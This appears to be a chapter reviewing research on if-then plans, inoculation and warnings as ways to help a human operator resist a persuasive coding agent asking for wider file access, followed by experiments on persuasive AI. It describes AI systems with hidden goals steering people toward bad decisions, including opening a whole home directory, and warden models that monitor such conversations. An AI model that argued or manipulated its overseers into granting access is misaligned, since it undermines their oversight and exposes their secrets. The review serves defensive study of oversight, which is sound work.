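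*Implementation intentions and test anxiety* (Parks-Stamm, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2010) describes experiments from the 1970s in which Patterson and Mischel left children alone with a boring pegboard task and Mr. Clownbox, a talking box dressed as a clown. The box lit up, had toys in a window in its chest, and sometimes invited the child to play. In the first experiment, children aged three to six had fifteen minutes with the clown while a hidden camera filmed them. Those with a plan for resisting it spent significantly longer on the pegs than those without one. Patterson and Mischel (1976) then compared two plans, "I'm not going to look at Mr. Clownbox" and "I'm going to look at my work", and found that only the first worked better than no plan.

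*If-Then Planning Helps School-Aged Children to Ignore Attractive Distractions* (Wieber, von Suchodoletz and colleagues, 2011) describes another experiment from 1976, in which some children learned to answer the clown with "No, I'm not going to look at Mr. Clown Box". This worked better than teaching children only that they could think of something to say that would help them not to look.

Gollwitzer and Schaal (1998), in *Metacognition in Action*, tested if-then plans on college students, who did arithmetic while clips from award-winning commercials played at random intervals. Some students had only the goal of not getting distracted. Others also planned either to ignore the clips or to work harder whenever one appeared. Plans to ignore the clips generally helped, but plans to work harder helped only students who weren't already highly motivated. Gollwitzer suggests that planning to work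 harder may have made the most motivated students try too hard.

Parks-Stamm and colleagues found a similar pattern among 51 New York students who solved multi-step arithmetic problems in their heads for fifteen minutes. Commercials ran in a corner of the screen for half of that time. Among the students more anxious about tests, those who planned to ignore the commercials finished 78 problems on average, while those who planned to try harder finished 54. The calmer students did about equally well with either plan.

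That difference is big, but it comes from only 23 anxious students. Because every student in the experiment had a plan, we can't tell how much of the difference is because ignoring helped and how much is because trying harder hurt.

### What the "if" adds

People who make plans in these experiments often get advice the comparison group doesn't get. If "ignore the clips" is good advice, it might work just as well without an if-part. Wieber and colleagues tested this with 49 children, aged six years and nine months on average. Half told themselves "I will ignore distractions!" and the other half "If there is a distraction, then I will ignore it!" They then sorted pictures into animals and vehicles by pressing one of two keys, with distractions on the screen above or on a television to the side. The table gives the average delay each distraction added to their responses, which took 0.8 to 0.95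 seconds without distraction.

| Distraction | Goal to ignore | If-then plan |
|---|---|---|
| Smiley faces | 62 ms | 52 ms |
| Cartoon pictures | 374 ms | 126 ms |
| Short cartoon clips | 972 ms | 245 ms |
| Cartoon on a television out of view | 407 ms | 74 ms |

The if-part helped a lot against cartoons but made no difference against smiley faces. But on the main screen, the children always saw the dullest distractions first, so they had been sorting pictures for longest when the cartoons appeared. The plan may have helped partly by countering boredom.

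Children with the plan looked at the television about as often as the others, but never for more than five seconds at a time. The other children looked for longer than that about once each, on average. The difference just missed statistical significance, and the camera had worked for only 34 of the children. However, Patterson and Mischel had also found that plans shortened children's looks at the clown without making them less frequent. An operator with a plan might similarly still feel the pull of a quick approval but get back to the folder path sooner.

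Gollwitzer and Oettingen report in *Planning Promotes Goal Striving* that if-then plans also helped people on an intelligence test. People who planned to tell themselves "I can solve this" whenever they started a new problem scored higher, but those who simply intended to tell themselves this did not.

### Cravings and nerves

Temptation can also come from a person's own thoughts. *Implementation Intentions and Shielding Goal Striving From Unwanted Thoughts and Feelings* (Achtziger, Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2008) starts from a theory of craving in which the first thought of chocolate comes automatically and takes little mental effort. Dwelling on that thought, however, takes up attention and brings on more like it. Someone who ignores the first thought might never start dwelling on it.

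In one experiment, researchers asked 92 students at a British university which high-fat food they had eaten most often in the past week, and how strongly they intended to eat half as much of it. About half of the students then told themselves three times that if they thought about the food, they would ignore the thought. A week later, these students reported eating it 1.6 fewer times than in the week before the experiment, and the others 0.7 fewer times. The difference between the groups works out to an effect size (d) of about 0.4.

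The result is weaker than it sounds. The planners had started out eating slightly more than the other group, and the two groups' final consumption, 2.7 and 3.3 times a week, did not differ significantly. The planners' average fell by about 37%, but Achtziger and colleagues conclude that they achieved the goal of halving their consumption, because a test found no significant difference between what they ate and half of what they had eaten before. All these figures rely on students' own reports of what they ate.

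Over half of the students scored below the middle of the scale for intending to cut down. The plan made a reliable difference only among students who strongly intended to cut down. They ate the food about 1.8 fewer times than similar students without a plan.

In a second experiment, tennis players planned to ignore nerves and irritation during competitions, and these plans also helped them reach their goals. Achtziger and colleagues point out that one feeling can be the cue for many events. The player doesn't have to predict whether a bad line call or a noisy crowd will upset her. For the operator, "if I feel rushed" would cover a late build, an impatient client and an insistent agent.

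### Ignoring, replacing and negating

Gollwitzer and Oettingen imagine someone who wants to avoid responding in an unfriendly way to a friend known for outrageous requests. She could plan not to respond that way (a negating plan), to answer in a friendly manner (a replacing plan), or to ignore the request (an ignoring plan). The evidence Gollwitzer cites against negating plans comes from Adriaanse and colleagues (2011), who also found that such plans can strengthen the unwanted habit. A likely reason is that "if I am sad, then I will not eat chocolate" still links sadness to chocolate.

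Yet "I'm not going to look at Mr. Clownbox" is a negating plan too, and it worked. Perhaps negation is mainly a problem when it can strengthen an existing habit, and the children had no habit of looking at the box. The operator may well have a habit of clicking "approve", especially if most requests are harmless. "Then I will not approve it" would bring to mind the action she wants to avoid.

Replacing plans can also fail against a habit. Gollwitzer and Oettingen compare the habit and the plan to two horses in a race, where a strong habit beats a weak plan, and they suggest ways to strengthen the plan. In one experiment, people who pictured the cue and the response while planning carried out the response almost 50% more often. In another, people who wanted to stop eating unhealthy snacks planned to eat a healthy one instead. Their plans worked better when the cue was a reason for snacking,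 such as boredom or wanting to be sociable, than when it was a setting, such as being at home. An operator who tends to approve things late in the day should therefore work out whether the reason is boredom, hurry or a wish to be helpful, and use that as her cue.

Ignoring seems to work best when it starts early. In a study of people with spider phobia that Gollwitzer describes, a plan to ignore spiders reduced the brain's visual response 120 milliseconds after a picture appeared, too soon for deliberate effort. But some things are hard to ignore. Bieleke and Wolff (2017) had women hold two interlinked rings for as long as possible without letting them touch. A plan to ignore the strain and keep going didn't help them last longer, and their sense of exertion rose more steeply towards the end. The experimenters also repeatedly asked how hard the task felt, which would not have helped the women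 ignore the strain. An operator who has to read the agent's messages would have similar trouble following a plan to ignore them.

Instead of planning against each interference, the operator could plan the task itself, an option Gollwitzer and Oettingen describe. In their example, a person decides beforehand what she will talk about with her friend, so her tiredness or irritation matters less. The operator could decide that whenever she opens a request, she will read the folder path first.

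### Tired and overloaded people

Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis reported a d of 1.28 for people whose self-control had supposedly run low, much larger than the 0.77 for plans meant to keep people on course. If half of the people without a plan reached a goal, a d of 1.28 would mean that about 90% of the planners did. The larger effect would make plans most useful to operators at the end of a long shift.

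The figure depends on ego depletion, the theory that using self-control drains a limited supply. Webb and Sheeran (2003) gave participants a Stroop task, in which they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and then tracing puzzles. Those who had used an if-then plan for the Stroop task showed no drop in performance on the puzzles, supposedly because the plan had spared their self-control. The theory looked secure at first, because *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (2010) pooled 83 studies and found that using self-control on one task made people significantly worse at the next.

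Large replications then found almost no effect. Hagger and colleagues (2016) had 23 laboratories run the same experiment on more than 2,000 people and found an average effect of 0.04. Vohs and colleagues (2021) coordinated 36 laboratories with about 3,500 people and found an effect of 0.06. If a short task doesn't use up self-control, a plan can't protect people from the loss. The earlier effect of 1.28 may therefore largely reflect chance and selective publication, and it is a poor basis for predicting how much a plan would help a tired overseer. However, these replications tested short tasks, so they don't show that an operator is as careful in her tenth hour as in her first.

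The evidence on divided attention is sounder, because it doesn't depend on the depletion theory. Brandstatter and colleagues found that plans made busy students faster. Gollwitzer reports the same for patients with frontal lobe injuries, who have trouble controlling their actions deliberately and who gained more from the plan than students did. So a plan may still work when an overseer has several things to watch at once, at least if the response is as simple as pressing a button.

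Motivation also affects self-control. Muraven and Slessareva, in *Mechanisms of Self-Control Failure*, found that people did better on a second test of self-control if they believed their efforts would help others or themselves. Tired overseers might therefore stick to a rule better if they know whom it protects.

People can also abandon a plan when keeping to it costs them money. Bieleke and colleagues describe three experiments in which 240 students had to pick a card of the right colour as fast as possible. One correct card always appeared early, but picking it had an unpleasant consequence. When the consequence was a burst of noise, students with only a goal picked the early card 74% of the time in the first quarter of the experiment and 60% in the last. Students who also had an if-then plan barely changed, going from 72% to 70%. The result was similar when the consequence was having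 to press the space bar repeatedly. But when picking the early card cost money, the planners fell from 72% to about 30%, while students with only a goal fell less, from 60% to 39%.

Bieleke and colleagues consider this healthy flexibility, and it was for the students, but it could be a problem for the operator. A ruined evening is bad for her, but it isn't evidence that the agent should have access to the home directory. Her employer therefore has another reason to make referrals quick. Wenzel et al. (2026), in *Beyond resistance*, cite research suggesting that people with good self-control have fewer desires that conflict with their goals, and aren't necessarily better at resisting desires in the moment.

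### Bored, hurried or keen to please

The experiments with commercials are a reasonable guide for a bored overseer. She can plan to ignore her phone if it lights up while she is reviewing a request, because she will miss nothing that matters to the review.

A hurried overseer who wants to click "approve" and be done could use the plan "If I notice that I want to approve this just to be finished, then I will open the referral form." This plan uses the reason for the lapse as its cue and gives her something else to do. Plans of this kind worked best against snacking.

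Someone keen to please may be more like the anxious students. Telling her to concentrate harder whenever the agent presses her might add to the strain. A simple first step, such as reading the folder path, seems safer, but experiments on arithmetic are weak evidence for advice about approving permissions.

These experiments can't show what effect a plan has when an agent persuades the operator instead of tempting her. The students knew that the commercials had nothing to do with their sums, and nobody tried to convince them otherwise. Mr. Clownbox talked to the children, but only to invite them to play. An agent gives reasons, and some of them may be true, whereas the commercials and the clown never offered anything that participants needed for their task.

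## Experiments on argument and social pressure

The third study in Gollwitzer and Brandstatter's 1997 paper comes closest to testing a scripted reply under argument. Sixty male students in Munich watched a video of a man making eight hostile statements about foreigners in Germany, whom they would later have to answer as convincingly as they could. On a second viewing, they pressed a button at the point in each statement that seemed best for interrupting. Some also committed to that moment by saying "I will speak up here!" For the last viewing, the researchers mixed in eight new statements, and the students could stop the tape whenever they liked and record a reply.

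Students with the plan spoke up an average of 4.8 seconds away from the moment they had marked, compared with 6.0 seconds for the others. Everyone had marked good moments, so marking them doesn't explain the difference, which only just reached significance. The measure counts speaking too early as well as too late, so the result shows that the planners kept closer to their chosen moment, but not necessarily that they answered faster.

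Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer write that planning did not make the students' arguments worse. That is true on average, but in the original paper the effect depended on the students' interest in the topic. Among those with a strong interest, two raters scored the planners' arguments higher, at 2.8 on a four-point scale compared with 2.3. Among the less interested students, the planners scored lower, at 2.4 compared with 2.7. Gollwitzer and Brandstatter conclude that a plan to argue back helps only people who have something good to say. Both differences are shaky because they come from one-tailed tests on halves of a small sample, but the conclusion is plausible. An operator who knows the build system well could plan to answer the agent's claims about it. A new employee would do better to plan to refer them to someone else.

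The students already disagreed with the man on the tape, and he couldn't answer their objections. The experiment measured how well they argued and when, so it provides little evidence about whether a plan would have kept a wavering listener from adopting his view.

### Requests from people we like

People often agree to a request for reasons unrelated to its merits. For example, when someone copies our posture and gestures, we like them more, usually without noticing, and are then more likely to do what they ask. Waitresses who mimic their customers get larger tips.

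Wieber, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2014), in *Strategic regulation of mimicry effects by implementation intentions*, tested whether a plan could protect people against the influence of mimicry. They asked 84 students to adopt the goal of being thrifty and saving money for important investments. Half of them also made an if-then plan to remind themselves of this goal whenever they felt tempted to buy something. The experimenter then interviewed each student for about five minutes on a supposedly unrelated subject, either copying the student's arm and foot positions or sitting still. Afterwards she put the student's four-euro payment on the desk and asked whether, as a favour, the student would instead take some coffee vouchers and chocolate bars, at €1.30 each, that she needed to use up before they expired.

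| Average spent | Experimenter sat still | Experimenter mimicked the student |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | €0.39 | €1.36 |
| Goal and if-then plan | €0.47 | €0.43 |

Mimicry more than tripled spending among students who had only the goal, but made no difference among those who also had an if-then plan. The interaction was only just significant (p = 0.04). None of the students suspected that the experimenter had copied them, so the planners resisted an influence they didn't know about. The operator may not notice an agent picking up her turns of phrase or sense of humour either, but her plan could still work if its cue is the request itself.

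However, the experimenter gave the students no reason to think that saving money was a mistake. She told them she had some chocolate to get rid of and would be grateful for help. A student could agree that she needed help and still want to save the money, whereas an AI agent with a good argument makes the operator question whether she should want to refuse.

A plan can also make people more open to influence. In another experiment in the same paper, 115 students watched a silent video of a domineering would-be investment banker, whom the researchers had described so that students would dislike him. Copying a disliked person's movements doesn't normally make people like that person more, and it didn't for students with no plan. But students who had planned to drop all prejudice when judging someone rated him 5.2 out of 7 if they had copied him and 4.1 if they hadn't. The plan served their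 goal of being fair-minded, but an operator who plans to give every request a fair hearing might become easier to charm in the same way.

Researchers have also tested if-then plans against priming, in which a word or picture supposedly nudges people's behaviour without their knowing it. In *Strategic Control Over the Unhelpful Effects of Primed Social Categories and Goals* (2012), thoughts of supermodels lowered people's scores on general knowledge questions, and thoughts of socialising made them mentally readier to drink. If-then plans prevented both effects. Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues tested plans against similar influences in *Self-regulation of priming effects on behavior* (2011), including an experiment in which people primed to be helpful let someone who asked for help interrupt their work. Many of the best-known priming effects have failed to replicate, and a plan can't protect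 anyone from an influence that doesn't exist, so these studies deserve less weight than the one on mimicry.

Open hostility is easier to study. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2009), in *Self-regulation of consumer decision making and behavior*, describe an experiment in which people took an attention test while listening to stigmatising comments about personal appearance. Those who had made an if-then plan to ignore the comments did as well as people who heard none. Simply intending to ignore them didn't help. But an operator who ignores an exception request, unlike someone who ignores an insult, may miss something they need to hear.

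### Negotiating and refusing

In a negotiation, unlike in these experiments, the other side responds. Trötschel and Gollwitzer (2006) had 45 pairs of students divide an island on behalf of two neighbouring countries. One student in each pair saw the island's regions as points to gain, and the other saw them as points to lose. People who think in terms of losses are reluctant to make concessions and usually get the better deal.

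When pairs of students divided an island worth 96 points without any instructions, the student facing losses finished an average of 7.4 points ahead. When both students had the goal of finding a fair solution, the gap was 3.8 points. When they also planned to answer any proposal for dividing the island with a fair one, the gap was 0.5 points. Pairs with the plan did significantly better than pairs with no instructions, but not significantly better than those with only the goal. With 15 pairs in each group, the experiment was too small to determine whether the if-then plan added anything.

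In a second experiment, which Gollwitzer and Sheeran summarise, both negotiators faced losses and the plan was to make a cooperative counterproposal. Pairs with this plan did as well together as pairs who had been thinking in terms of gains. They were also more likely to trade, each giving way on the regions that mattered less to them. Trading this way takes some thought, so the plan doesn't seem to have made them rigid.

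These plans helped people make concessions, but the operator wants help refusing. If she planned to answer every exception request with a fair counterproposal, she might offer the agent one folder when it asks for the whole home directory. That could be sensible, but it would also reward an agent for asking for more than it needs. Gollwitzer also describes a study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Players who had planned to control their anger were less likely to reject unfair offers. They earned more as a result, but an operator who planned to stay calm and agreeable with a pushy agent might also approve more of its requests.

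Refusal plans for adolescents are closer to what an overseer needs. Conner, Grogan and colleagues (2019) ran a large trial in English schools, in which pupils aged 11 and 12 planned how they would refuse a cigarette, while pupils in the comparison schools made plans about homework. The pupils made their plans eight times over four years, and by the end somewhat fewer of those with refusal plans said they had ever smoked. A pupil offered a cigarette faces another person who wants them to accept and may give reasons ("one won't hurt"). But most 11-year-olds have already heard that smoking is bad for them, and few of their friends will argue otherwise with much skill. The pupils also repeated their plans, so an employer who has overseers make a plan only once, during training, shouldn't expect the same result.

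### When the argument is against the goal

Almost everyone in these experiments wanted to achieve the goal their plan served. The thrifty students rated their commitment to saving at 5.25 out of 7 before the experimenter offered them chocolate. A persuasive agent would try to change people's commitment to the goal.

Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer (2005), in *The Interplay Between Goal Intentions and Implementation Intentions*, asked whether a plan still works when the goal behind it is weak. In their first study, 85 students said how many hours they intended to study on their own each day of the coming week. Some also wrote down when and where they would study. Planning was associated with about 1.4 more hours of study a day among students whose intentions were one standard deviation above average, 0.7 more hours among those with average intentions, and 0.3 more hours among those one standard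 deviation below average. The last figure was not significantly different from zero.

Students with a weak intention here were those who intended to study less, roughly an hour and a half a day instead of nearly three. They may have been committed to their hour and a half and had little trouble managing it. So we can't learn much from the study about someone who has come to doubt that she should be doing the thing at all. The breast self-examination study described earlier is more informative. Sheeran and colleagues report that 64% of the women who planned examined themselves, compared with 100% of those who also had a strong intention to do it.

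The second study tried to activate the goal of being fast. Students solved visual puzzles and were told to be as accurate as possible. Some planned to press the key as soon as they thought they had the answer, while the rest made an irrelevant plan. Before the puzzles, they all searched a grid for hidden words. For half of them, the words included "fast", "hasten" and "sprint". The table shows the average time they took per puzzle.

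| Hidden words | Irrelevant plan | Plan to answer fast |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6.1 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| About speed | 6.6 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

Sheeran and colleagues conclude that the plan worked only when the goal of speed was active, but their data don't firmly support "only". Students who saw neutral words were also 0.7 seconds quicker with the plan. This difference wasn't significant, but only 40 students were left in the analysis, and the effect size was a medium 0.56. It is safer to conclude that an active goal makes a plan work better, though even this conclusion relies on priming.

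This dependence could prevent some mistaken refusals by the operator when a rule has lost its purpose. But her plan would weaken just as much if the agent had talked her out of a rule that still mattered.

An agent could also argue against planning itself. Gollwitzer and Sheeran describe an experiment in which Achtziger and colleagues told some participants that their personality type succeeds by staying flexible, and told others that theirs succeeds by sticking to plans. Plans had less effect on the first group. So an agent might not need to mention passwords or folders. It could make the flattering and partly true claim that good overseers use their judgement and only bad ones follow a script.

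None of these experiments tested whether people who had made a plan would still follow it after being persuaded that its goal was wrong. The nearest evidence is the experiment described earlier in which a plan briefly continued to affect behavior after its goal was gone. If refusals work the same way, a plan may keep the operator refusing for a while even if it doesn't stop her from being persuaded.

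Acting on a plan can also change what people think. Gollwitzer and Sheeran describe a study in which shoppers received a sample of a new cleaning product, and some planned when, where and for what they would use it. Two weeks later, the planners had used it twice as often as the other shoppers and liked it better. But the planners could see whether the product cleaned well. An operator who refuses a request usually never finds out what would have happened if she had agreed, so she can't learn to like the rule in the same way.

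### Refuting the argument in advance

Inoculation is meant to protect the belief directly. The social psychologist William McGuire developed it in the early 1960s, by analogy with vaccines. He worked with beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. People hold such beliefs firmly but have never had to defend them, and he found that a single persuasive essay could greatly weaken them. So he first gave some participants a few arguments against the belief, each followed by a refutation. When they later read a stronger attack, they held on to the belief much better than people with no preparation. Reading arguments in favour of the belief protected it much less. The refutations also helped against arguments they hadn't covered, which suggests that people had learned something more general than a set of answers.

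Banas and Rains (2010) combined 54 tests of inoculation in a meta-analysis. Compared with no preparation, inoculation had an average effect of d = 0.43, which means about two thirds of inoculated people would resist an attack better than the average unprepared person. Compared with supportive arguments alone, the average effect was 0.22. These effects are for attitudes, so comparing them with the figures for if-then plans would not show which method works better.

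The evidence is less clear on how long the protection lasts. Banas and Rains found no reliable relation between the size of the effect and the delay before the attack. In more recent experiments on misinformation, Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that inoculation by text or video could still work after a month, while the effect of a game faded sooner. Forgetting explained much of the decline, and reminders helped. An operator who seldom gets a difficult request would probably need reminders too.

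For her, inoculation might mean going through the agent's likely reasons with a colleague from the security team:

- "I only need to read the files." Reading is enough to copy a password.
- "The workaround will take most of a day." The security team may be able to supply the one missing file within an hour.
- "The rule was written for less reliable agents." Then the person who wrote it should be the one to change it.

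The first answer is the most valuable, because "read-only" sounds harmless to anyone who is thinking about damage rather than secrets. But that answer would be wrong on a throwaway machine that holds no secrets, and an operator who has learned to treat "read-only" as a trick may refuse there as well.

Psychologists have argued about this side effect in research on fake news. Some inoculation games teach players to recognise manipulative techniques, and afterwards the players rate false headlines as less reliable. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed several studies of these games and found that players had mostly become more suspicious of all headlines, including true ones, and were no better at telling true from false. A later meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues (2025), covering 33 experiments and a wider range of inoculation methods, found that inoculation helped people tell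 reliable from unreliable content without making them more suspicious in general. The later analysis is broader, so it should probably carry more weight, but the games that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham examined may still have this side effect.

This difference matters for an overseer. In the earlier example of a skilled persuader, the operator could find no fault in the arguments for 90% of legitimate requests and 65% of illegitimate ones. If inoculation halves the second figure and leaves the first alone, the chance that a faultless-looking request is legitimate rises from 13% to 24%. If it halves both figures, because she has become more critical of every argument, the chance stays at 13%. Even 24% is far below the 91% she would need when a wrong grant does ten times as much harm as a right one does good. Inoculation of this strength would help her see through more bad arguments, but she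 would still need to check requests whose arguments seemed faultless before granting them.

### Warning that persuasion is coming

A forewarning takes less preparation, because nobody has to work out the arguments beforehand. It is a notice that someone is about to try to change people's minds, and it sometimes includes the subject. Wood and Quinn (2003) ran two meta-analyses of forewarning experiments, one of people's attitudes after they received the message and one of their attitudes while they were still waiting for it. After the message, people who had been warned were generally less persuaded than people who hadn't.

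People still waiting to hear an argument tended to shift towards its position when they didn't care much about the subject. A likely explanation is that they didn't want to look gullible, and partly agreeing in advance let them avoid seeming easily persuaded. When the subject mattered to them, they were more inclined to hold to their own view. A warning might therefore help least with an overseer who regards the folder rule as somebody else's business, and her if-then plan is also likely to be the weakest.

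As used in these experiments, a warning also stays useful for less time than a refutation, since the message usually follows within minutes or in the same session. Showing the operator a notice above every request could solve the delay, but she would probably stop reading it. A general warning also gives her no information for telling a sound request from an unsound one. She may catch more bad requests if the warning makes her look harder at the reasons, but if it makes her dislike whoever is asking, she will turn down more of the good ones too. Only experiments with AI systems can show whether people respond to a warning in the same way when the persuader is an AI.

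### Using them together

The operator's plan might not catch a request that she copy the settings file into the project folder herself. A warning might make her pause without telling her what to look for. If she had practised refuting this request, she would know that settings files often contain passwords and that copying one into the folder gives the agent the same secrets by another route. But she would have to remember the refutation late in the day, with a build waiting, and if-then plans are good at helping people remember things at the right moment.

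That suggests putting the refutation inside the plan: "If the agent says it only needs to read files, then I will tell myself that reading is enough to copy a password, and refer the request." The refutation supports her belief in the rule, while referring the request is the action she takes. Including the refutation might backfire, though, since "if-then-why" plans have worked less well than plain ones.

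Nobody seems to have tested such a combination against a live persuader. Gollwitzer and Sheeran suggested in 2009 that plans could direct people's attention to the strong arguments in a message and away from the likeability of its source, but noted that researchers had not yet studied this in consumer decisions. The experiment with the Munich students came close. They planned when to object and had heard half of the arguments beforehand, but they had to supply their own refutations, and those who knew little about the subject may have been better off without a plan.

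## Experiments with persuasive AI systems

Unlike the man on the Munich videotape, a conversational AI system can answer objections. Researchers have now tested how such systems affect the opinions, purchases and decisions of many thousands of people. Almost all the participants were members of the public who were paid to take part, and none of the studies used trained overseers.

### How strong the pressure is

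*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults that measured what people did as well as what they thought. Some participants talked for about seven minutes with a leading AI model that tried to get them to sign a real petition, for example on nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign, they had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. In the first experiment, they were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had discussed a neutral subject with an AI. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points.

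The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Models that focused on facts about the issue did well at raising support for the petition, but in the second experiment they were the worst of eight approaches at getting people to sign. With only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other, the researchers could have missed a moderate link between changing opinions and getting signatures. Still, clicking "approve" is an action, like signing, so studies of opinions may be a poor guide to it. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. An operator who already wants the build finished may be in a similar position, needing only a push from the agent.

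People can also find an AI convincing without acting on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. They judged the AI advisers more trustworthy and more convincing than the human ones, but donations did not differ between the groups. However, giving advice is a milder test than trying to bring about a particular choice. Whether AI systems persuade better than people seems to depend on the setting. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found conflicting results in earlier studies and traced much of the disagreement to differences in context.

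Most of these experiments pay people to have a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the subject has to come up by itself. They randomly assigned 3,160 registered voters to use different versions of a general-purpose chatbot for eight weeks. One version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. This moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then, after the eight weeks, had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the effect was about 1 percentage point for the covert chatbot and about 21 for the open conversation.

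There were few opportunities for the hidden persuasion, and four in ten people in that group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. That is less reassuring for the operator, whose situation is closer to the single open conversation, because the agent can raise the subject of access whenever a task gives it a reason to and her job is to read the request.

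### Telling people what they are talking to

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, unlike the Act's rules on human oversight, already applies. Since 2 August 2026, it has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. In the week before that date, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether such a notice protects people by having 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026).

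Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label identifying the AI. The label added almost no new information, since at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and that it was meant to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points (d = 0.25 for the effect of the fuller notice).

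A general reminder that she may be reading one side of the case could be worth showing to the operator, even though she knows that the agent is an AI and can see what it is asking for. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) suggests that such a reminder might help. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a short warning that AI models can be set up to persuade, and may present information selectively, cut the change in people's attitudes by 48%. Adding which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference.

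But the difference was small in absolute terms, about two points on a 100-point scale. The warning didn't significantly lower people's trust in AI, which is encouraging, but a question about trust can't show whether they still accepted good arguments. Both studies were also mainly about political opinions, on which reasonable people differ. The folder rule is different because a fact about the machine often settles whether the exception is safe.

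*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose books and AI models steered some of them towards sponsored ones, mostly without their noticing. Labels like those on existing shopping sites seemed inadequate to protect shoppers. Even after the researchers had fully explained the manipulation, the vast majority of participants kept the book they had chosen.

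### Warnings during the conversation

A warning can also appear when the system says something suspicious. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat window that points out manipulative tactics in the AI's messages and explains what hidden aim they might serve. In an experiment with 488 people, those who saw these explanations shifted their beliefs towards the AI's aim 78% less than those who didn't. But every participant was talking to a manipulative system, so the experiment didn't test how the warnings would affect people taking honest advice.

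*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared warnings during a chat with preparation beforehand. Its 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes made manipulative suggestions. In one exchange, it promoted a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. A cartoon dog beside the chat barked when a separate AI model detected manipulation. The table shows how often people followed the manipulative suggestions.

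| Protection | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59% |
| Warning at the moment, which people could dismiss | 54% |
| Warning at the moment, with a compulsory written reply | 63% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss differed significantly from no protection. The two briefings came fairly close, and with 30 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, so it doesn't show that preparing in advance is useless. It also doesn't show that the compulsory reply did harm, because the two kinds of warning didn't differ significantly from each other.

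Participants could also flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative message. Some may have noticed the manipulation and not bothered to flag it. But the dismissable warnings changed what people chose without making them flag more, so people can apparently resist manipulation without identifying it. This is another reason not to use "if the agent tries to manipulate me" as the cue of a plan.

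Part of the difficulty is that manipulation has no clear boundary. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define rational persuasion as offering relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation as exploiting people's biases or misrepresenting information. They add that the two are hard to separate in practice because many conversations contain both. For example, the agent's four reasons for needing the home directory could all be true and still not mention the passwords stored there.

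### The warden experiment

The study closest to the operator's situation includes a request for the home directory. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, gave 120 people recruited online four decisions to make, each after a conversation with an AI system:

- which of two candidates to hire
- which of three funds to invest in
- whether to present a bold or a safe strategy to a company's board
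- what files a coding agent could have access to while it built a website

Two of each participant's four systems, chosen at random, were honest assistants. The other two had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate, buy a fund with a high broker's fee or open the whole home directory. Some participants also had a warden, a second AI model that read the conversation and could send them private advice. The warden couldn't block messages or make the decision.

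The systems with a hidden goal succeeded in 65.4% of cases without a warden and 30.4% with one. The reduction was 39 percentage points for file access, 45 for the investment and 38 for the board presentation. For hiring it was only 19 points, which was not statistically significant. These results come from 240 decisions, an average of 30 for each combination of task and condition (warden or no warden), so the figures for single tasks are rough.

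The 65.4% doesn't measure persuasion alone, because some people might have picked the wrong fund or opened too many folders without any encouragement. The experiment had no group that decided without talking to an AI. The comparison between people with and without a warden is more reliable because both groups faced the same systems.

The rate is close to the 65% that the earlier calculation assumed for a skilled persuader, although it measures decisions, while the 65% refers to arguments in which the operator can find no fault. The experiment still makes the assumption look realistic, which supports the conclusion that a convincing request is weak evidence of a legitimate one.

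Wardens also made people more cautious with honest assistants. With a warden, the share of these conversations that ended in the right decision fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, the warden too often treated an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the file task, it objected when an honest agent asked to read the whole website folder to find a picture and a short text. Participants there usually offered to upload the particular files or paste in the text rather than refusing outright. This took little effort and was enough to complete the task. An operator could do the same with the settings file after checking it for passwords.

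The warden's advice helped people tell honest assistants from the others, though imperfectly, rather than simply making them suspicious of everything. Suppose that 90% of conversations with honest assistants would have ended well without the warden. If it had lowered the odds of agreement as much for honest assistants as for the others, that figure would have fallen by about 22 points, far more than 8.6.

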